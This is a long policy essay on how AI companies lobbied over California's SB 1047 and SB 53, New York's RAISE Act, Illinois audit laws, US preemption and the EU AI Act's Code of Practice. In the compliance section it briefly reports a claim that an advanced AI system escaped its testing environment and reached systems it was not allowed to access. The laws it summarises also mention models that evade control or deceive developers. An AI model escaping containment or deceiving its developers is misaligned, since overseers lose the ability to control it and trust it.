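Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (*SB 1047 Veto Message*). He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied the same strict standards to large systems whether they were doing something trivial or making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

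In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that there must be "severe consequences for bad actors". He did not object to the bill's provisions on fines, injunctions, audits or whistleblowers. He also did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. OpenAI got the result it had asked for, but Newsom gave different reasons. The changes Anthropic proposed in its July letter would have kept the size threshold he objected to and allowed the state only to raise it.

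The reasons Newsom gave for vetoing the bill may not have been his real ones. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's views while he could still change the text. Teri Olle, who directed one of the sponsoring groups, blamed the "power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom had certainly heard from opponents, including several of California's Democrats in Congress, who had urged him to veto the bill if it passed, but none of this shows which argument persuaded him.

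### Did the advice improve the bill?

Critics have a good case that Anthropic weakened the bill. It asked the state to drop fines for inadequate precautions and the proposed agency whose experts would have looked for them, and lawmakers moved the bill toward both requests. The attorney general kept the power to seek an injunction but lost the agency that would have advised on when to use it. These changes also served Anthropic's interests, since it would have been among the first companies to face those fines. This doesn't amount to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it was one episode and the public's interest in the lost provisions is debatable, but it is what the early stages of capture would look like.

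Defenders can answer that the amended bill was still far stricter than anything then in force in the United States. Developers would have had to publish frameworks, take reasonable care, undergo yearly audits, report incidents within three days and avoid releasing any model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Wiener refused several requests that would have narrowed the bill further. In return for the amendments, a leading developer told the governor that the law would probably do more good than harm, which undercut the claim that no frontier developer could accept it.

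Which side is right depends on whether the bill would have become law if Anthropic had never written. Anthropic had predicted that its changes would broaden support, but there is little sign of this in the public record. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and by 30 to 9 in August. Six more senators voted the second time, and the campaign against the bill had grown in between, so opposition might have been even greater without the amendments. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledging the improvements but saying that substantial problems remained with the bill's basic design. In the explanation reported by the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), Devon Mathis, a Republican who voted yes, talked about the need for guardrails, not about concessions to the industry.

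Better evidence about legislators is needed to determine whether the amendments changed the outcome. A bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so the amendments changed the result on the floor only if they won over at least eight of the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, or ten of the 30 senators. Vote counts that Wiener's staff made in July, or messages from members who gave their reasons at the time, could show whether that happened. Records from the Appropriations Committee might be more useful still, because the bill could have died there, and the amendments kept it alive if Wicks would have held it back in its July form.

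Newsom vetoed the amended bill for reasons that applied just as much to the stricter July version, so he is unlikely to have signed that version either. California would probably have had no law in 2024, with or without Anthropic's letter. If so, the amendments deprived Californians of nothing that year, and they didn't save the bill either. If they did harm, it was by lowering the starting point for later legislation such as SB 53, the 2025 law that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as narrower than its predecessor.

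Drafts of the veto message and notes of the governor's meetings could overturn this conclusion. If they showed that Newsom had been close to signing and wanted a developer's clear endorsement first, then Anthropic's refusal to go beyond "likely" would have mattered more than any of its amendments. If he had objected to the fines in July and dropped that objection in August, the amendments would have removed at least one obstacle. If he had decided by midsummer to veto any bill that singled out the largest models, the provisions Anthropic and Wiener negotiated in August had no effect on his decision.

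## After the veto: later state laws and the push for one federal rule

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed, and New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. These laws are a better test than SB 1047 of whether a developer's support can help pass a bill that would otherwise fail, and of what legislators give up to get that support.

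### What SB 53 requires

Scholars from Stanford and Berkeley led the expert group with the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group's final report, published in June 2025, called for developers to disclose how they manage risks and to report serious incidents, and it stressed evaluation by outsiders. Wiener said he had written SB 53 to align with these findings, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

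SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as SB 1047. Most of the duties fall only on companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, these large developers must:

- publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days;
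- publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

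The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty. SB 1047's maximum for a first fine would have been at least $10 million, but its final text mostly reserved fines for harm or imminent danger. The state can impose SB 53's smaller penalty on a developer simply for not publishing a framework.

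SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard of safety. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, annual audits, or ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer can also loosen its framework, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### How much of it Anthropic had proposed

Much of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in its July 2024 letter. The table compares the two and lists other people who could have been the source of each idea.

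| Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write and publish their own frameworks | The same | SB 1047's final text; the expert group |
| Before any harm, act only against missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Penalties for missing documents, unreported incidents and ignored frameworks; a ban on materially false statements | Trade groups that wanted lighter enforcement |
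| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The expert group, for the duty to report |
| No new regulator | None; existing state offices take on the work | Opponents of the 2025 bill |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | The same | Opponents of the 2025 bill |
| No catch-all clause on other grave harms; military operations excluded | A closed list of harms; lawful federal activity excluded | Opponents of the 2025 bill |
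| Courts weigh a framework's quality after a catastrophe | Absent | None |

The 15-day deadline is the best sign of Anthropic's influence. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours in every version, New York's bill did the same, and the committee's analysis doesn't attribute the longer deadline to the expert group. SB 53 already included the 15-day deadline by July 2025, when trade groups complained about it. Still, deadlines like this are common, and Wiener could have arrived at it without Anthropic.

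Most of the other ideas are at least as likely to be due to the expert group or the bill's opponents as to Anthropic. By 2025 almost everyone involved agreed that developers should publish frameworks. The exclusions for contractors and federal activity came late, in response to opponents. Anthropic may have been the first to put the package together, but that doesn't show that California took it from Anthropic.

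The last row matters most because SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks but leaves out the liability that Anthropic had counted on to deter weak frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, though Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further.

### What the bill lost before Anthropic endorsed it

The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0. By 5 September 2025, a week before the deadline for passing bills, Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. He dropped the independent audits that were to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. The new text also no longer covered some incidents that hadn't caused actual harm, and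 it barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later, the first major AI company to do so. It told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The bill therefore required little new of Anthropic, but it could still be useful. Anthropic argued that as models grew more powerful, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a law would stop them.

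In August, OpenAI (2025) instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got part of this, since the bill lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of the state's, but only if they are at least as strict and aim at catastrophic risk. The bill gives no such credit for the EU Code. KQED linked to a Politico story whose headline mentioned apparent input from OpenAI and others in the September amendments. That is worth following up, but it doesn't show which company asked for which change.

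Google and Meta left most of the arguing to trade groups. The Chamber of Progress, which counts Google among its members, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google and Meta, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The three groups called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

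The same three groups also wanted the law to cover small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A large company hoping to burden its smaller rivals would request this, but Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted small companies exempt. The groups may have been looking for another reason to oppose the bill. They also had some expert support, since Newsom's expert group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

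Meta and OpenAI spoke more favorably of the law after Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI described it as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", if California implemented it correctly (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But Anthropic was the only major AI company to have publicly supported the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

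The concessions in SB 53 seem to have gained hardly any votes in the legislature. The Senate approved its final text by 29 votes to 8, and had approved the far stricter SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The obstacle was the governor, who objected in 2024 mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost. Yet he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold and added a revenue test. That makes it more likely that SB 1047's strictness already bothered him in 2024, and that he would not have signed SB 53 without its lighter duties.

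California would probably have passed something like SB 53 without Anthropic. The company's endorsement probably helped, because it showed Newsom that at least one leading developer could accept the bill's duties. But Newsom had commissioned the expert report that the bill was based on, so he would have had a hard time explaining a veto.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it the following year.

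| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act with agreed amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
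| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Dedicated regulator | None | New office, paid for by developers | None |

Hochul asked for the changes after the technology industry had lobbied against the bill for months. She first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with California's text. The legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from the California law while keeping New York's 72-hour deadline and adding a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The amended law also requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", while California's law requires them to describe only their "approach".

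Developers' positions followed the same pattern as in California. Trade groups representing Google and Meta opposed the bill during 2025, and Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it. After Hochul signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. The original bill had passed both houses without the backing of either company.

The concessions in California also helped weaken New York's bill. They gave Hochul a less strict law to copy, one that a leading developer had already called good. The New York bill lost a ban on releasing dangerous models and nine-tenths of its maximum penalty, and most of what replaced them came from SB 53. Whether the public lost as much depends on what Hochul would have done without the California text. She could have let the bill die by not signing it before the end of the year. If she would have done that, the California text may have saved the bill.

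OpenAI counts both states as successes. Chris Lehane calls the company's approach "reverse federalism". If Congress is deadlocked, the company tries to get enough large states to pass matching laws that those laws become the national standard. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, described the aim as state laws "that the industry can live with". Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success, but the New York amendments are what this strategy would be expected to produce.

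### Independent auditors

Developers' support may have made more difference to auditing. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which resembles SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance with the law every year and to publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement. Senator Scott Wiener's office calls SB 315 the first American law to require third-party safety auditors.

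A year earlier, Wiener had dropped a similar requirement that would not have started until 2030. Illinois may have succeeded because the developers had changed their position. Another possible reason is that models had become visibly more dangerous by then, which may have persuaded both the legislators and the companies.

OpenAI also backed a very different Illinois bill that spring. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), SB 3444 would limit when people could sue a developer over a catastrophe, as long as the company had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. This would remove the deterrent Anthropic had relied on in 2024. A developer could publish a weak framework and cite its publication as part of its defence after a disaster.

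California approached auditing more cautiously. *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists several earlier bills that had included mandatory AI audits. As of July 2026, none had become law with the requirement intact. Trade groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common standards and no one to discipline bad auditors.

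Newsom signed two bills that address this complaint on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary scheme for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The July version of the bill gave this job to a new seven-member commission, but the final version puts the scheme under the existing Government Operations Agency, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

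The trade groups did not welcome SB 813, which offered a solution to the problem they had described. TechNet opposed it because other states were writing their own standards and developers might face conflicting ones. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about every use of AI, and preferred established standards bodies. Both objections are reasonable, but they also show how calling for standards before audits can delay audits indefinitely.

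Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Both endorsements came after the Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7.

Anthropic has split from Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

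### Compliance so far

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework that follows the law's requirements, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, according to the website TensorFeed. Outsiders can't easily check compliance beyond these published documents, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and the summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must report to the legislature annually from 1 January 2027, but their reports will contain only anonymous totals.

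The low number of reportable incidents may also mislead people. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to access. SB 53 would require a report of such an escape only if it killed or injured someone, a catastrophic risk led to harm, or the model deceived its developer in a way that made catastrophe more likely. When Wiener narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in 2025, he therefore excluded some of the early warnings that would be most useful to a regulator.

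The other laws are too new to judge. The RAISE Act and SB 813 take effect in January 2027, and New York's new office will not publish its first annual report until 2028.

### Preemption

Congress could override all of these laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to attach a ten-year ban on state AI laws to their main tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that David Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position", but that some conservative House Republicans vowed to oppose it. Anthropic also opposed it. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July.

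This would have been the most damaging outcome for oversight, because Congress offered no federal duties to replace the state laws. The Senate vote is good evidence that the industry had not captured Congress, because only one senator sided with the White House's AI adviser and several of the world's richest companies in trying to block state regulation.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were still pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Trump called for a single federal standard in November, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Wiener told The New Republic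 that preemption "keeps coming back".

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argued that preemption would require support from both parties. The House bills of 2026 were an attempt to win that support by offering Democrats real federal duties in exchange for a uniform rule. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have made large developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. Auditors would have checked whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. In July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, the act keeps independent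 audits and incident reporting and sets one national standard for both.

For Californians, this would improve on SB 53, which doesn't require audits, and would give up little protection against catastrophic risk. But if the national standard is a ceiling, a state such as Massachusetts couldn't later require evaluations every four months, even if experience showed that two a year were too few. If it is only a floor, states could still go further, but companies wouldn't get the uniformity they want.

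Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that disagreements over how far to go on safety threatened the bipartisan talks in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the industry had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, but CCIA was still arguing for a single rulebook in late November while Congress considered a federal floor.

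| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption: latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it in September 2025, after the amendments and before the final vote | Criticised the bill; supported the law after signing | Only with a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risk (June 2026) |
| OpenAI | Asked in August 2025 for credit for following other schemes; gave guarded approval after signing | Supported the law after signing | Wants mandatory national rules; will support state laws until Congress acts (September 2026) |
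| Google | Trade groups opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | Lobbied to block state rules (August 2025); CCIA still wants one rulebook |
| Meta | Trade groups opposed it; called it a positive step after signing | Trade groups opposed it | Lobbied to block state rules (August 2025); CCIA still wants one rulebook |

OpenAI's position changed the most. In March 2025 it wanted the federal government to override the states, and by September 2026 Lehane was asking for mandatory federal rules based on what models can do. Anthropic's public position was the strictest of the four. In June 2026 it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). It also published a framework for that replacement that would let independent evaluators see unredacted risk reports and leave them largely free to publish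 their concerns.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder legally. In June, Amodei had called for a government power to block such releases. Hashim added that the draft undercut Anthropic's long-standing promise to use its influence to push for adequate rules.

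Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published framework into legislative language at policymakers' request. He said it had gone to only a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft need not contain a company's ideal law, but objected that it still shows legislators what the company would accept. That seems right, because a senator who receives a bill from the developer with the strictest reputation has little reason to demand more than it contains.

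Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The harshest criticism came from people who want much stricter regulation than Congress is likely to pass, and a revised version may address some of it. But the company agreed to change the text only after a newspaper printed it. If the draft had stayed private, anyone who judged Anthropic by its essays and public letters would have believed it was asking Congress for more than it was.

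## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Congress is still debating a single rule for American developers, but the EU already has common rules for general-purpose AI models in its AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The big American companies lobbied over these rules, as did two smaller European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Whether they weakened the law depends heavily on which draft the final text is compared with.

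### From the 2021 proposal to OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated the uses of AI. It would have banned a few, such as "social scoring" by governments, and put strict duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most AI would have faced very few rules or none, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. A company that built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but OpenAI would have had no duties for the model itself.

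Large developers began to worry in 2022, when legislators in the Council and the Parliament drafted changes that would have extended the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes OpenAI's response, based on Commission documents that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests.

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. An official source told TIME that the company seemed afraid of overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI was more specific in September, when it sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo compared its requests with the position that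 Parliament adopted in June 2023 for the final negotiations. The last column below adds the law as passed.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | A separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties | Separate duties for general-purpose models, heavier for the largest |
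| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass as human work | Amendment absent | Amendment absent; developers must mark AI-generated content |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions | Similar exemption |

OpenAI also wanted developers to be able to make quick safety updates to a system without a long official assessment first. Perrigo reports no matching change.

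Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for TIME, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that the Act had changed substantially since then. The company said it supported the EU's goals and had supported the new category of foundation models.

OpenAI was not solely responsible for the outcome. Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use. OpenAI also had a decent case. The high-risk duties assume a product with a known purpose, and nobody can assess in advance every use of a model that writes both poems and job adverts. The amendment about text that could pass as human-written would have covered most of what ChatGPT does, while a duty to label AI-generated content addresses the deception more directly.

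The white paper looks worse next to OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI described its safeguards as "industry-leading" and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but refused when lawmakers proposed making them the legal minimum. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for licensing and told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat. In OpenAI's defence, the Senate hearing came eight months after the white paper, and ChatGPT had launched in between, so the company could have changed its mind.

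Whatever OpenAI's influence, the Parliament's June 2023 text would still have imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model. Developers would have had to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to register their models and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. These requirements were lighter than the high-risk duties from 2022 but much heavier than anything in the 2021 proposal.

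### France, Germany and Italy step in

The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council. By October 2023, negotiators were moving toward light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November the talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on the models themselves. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking it.

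France and Germany each had a national company to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was only a few months old, but its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also held shares in it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying models, and Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Berlin. Both companies feared that European start-ups would have to spend money on compliance that they needed to catch up with OpenAI and Google. This is the complaint that safety rules shield leading developers from competitors, but in Europe the competitors had influence with two of the largest governments.

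The American companies were lobbying too. In a press release during the talks, Corporate Europe Observatory said that the large member states were acting "under pressure from Big Tech and their own industry", and Social Europe wrote that their opposition had severely derailed the negotiations. In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it, which made some members of the Parliament suspicious of Mistral's earlier appeals to European independence. Both companies already wanted the duties to fall on somebody else, so Microsoft had no need to direct Mistral's lobbying, and there is no public evidence that it did.

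Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session of about 36 hours. All providers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for their developers, must:

- keep technical documentation, and give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $50 billion in revenue,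 the maximum is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

So the three governments did not get their main demand, an absence of binding duties. Smaller developers still gained a lot compared with the Parliament's text, because those below the threshold no longer had to show that they had reduced their models' risks. In December 2023 the threshold covered the largest American models but probably none of Mistral's or Aleph Alpha's.

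In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in preventing the duties the group thought foundation models needed, but the December deal made that look premature. The final Act gave developers far more obligations to the public than the 2021 proposal had. It was weaker than the Parliament's June 2023 text for most models, though more specific about testing and incidents for the largest. If the Parliament's text would have become law without the lobbying, the companies and their governments deprived the public of some protection. But the Parliament could not have passed it alone, and the Council was never likely to accept all of it.

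### Who wrote the Code

The Act's most important duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, takes up only a few lines. Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* that the Act called for a Code of Practice to spell out what developers should do while outside bodies write the technical standards. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code. About 1,000 interested parties could comment on the drafts in writing and at meetings.

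*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, examined how much access model developers and other participants had to the drafting of the code. It draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. The office invited the model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up almost half of the invited developers.

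The other 350 or so organisations took part in large online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through an app, where participants could vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards, hoping to find allies. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

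Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

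There were good reasons to hold those workshops, because the developers know what a test costs and would have to carry out whatever the Code required. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The secrecy is harder to defend. According to the investigation's sources, the AI Office never circulated minutes of the developer workshops, despite a commitment to do so. Unless civil society groups learn what the developers said, they can't respond to it as the second expert does in Krishna and Morgan's model.

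In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also complained that, in the final weeks, the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading American companies that wanted a weaker Code.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. In June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that one of the firms, Wavestone, had won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The third contractor was the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft.

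Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising is a source of influence, because the experts could not have read every comment closely, but nobody has shown that a summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. No ruling on the complaint has been widely reported.

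### What changed between the drafts

The strongest evidence of influence comes from comparing the companies' papers with the drafts. Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of systemic risks that every developer of a large model had to assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to the optional list.

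Two competitors don't write identical sentences by chance. They may have coordinated directly, as Corporate Europe Observatory concludes, or both may have copied a trade group's draft. In either case, the experts did not receive two independent opinions.

Google's requests are public because Germany requires lobbyists to file their papers. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), an entry in the official register, lists six papers on the Code, 130 pages in all, that Google sent to three ministries and members of the German parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. In the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google complained that the second draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. It asked for "reasonable efforts" to be the standard for copyright checks. It also opposed mandatory third-party assessments and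 said the list of risks should include only those a developer can reduce in the model itself.

The table follows the disputed provisions through the last two drafts to the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | Optional in most cases | Not on the fixed list, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for systemic risks |
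| Training data obtained from others | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate commitment |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | "Appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |
| Outside assessment before release | Required | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

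The third draft of the Code included the phrase Google wanted on copyright. The final version moved further toward the industry's position on training data from third parties, but back toward the position of authors and publishers on infringing output. A source at a nonprofit told the investigators that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

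The rules on catastrophic risks fared better. In both the third draft and the final Code, developers of the largest models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The final Code also kept outside assessment, which Google had opposed, though a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code has ten, partly because the drafters merged several.

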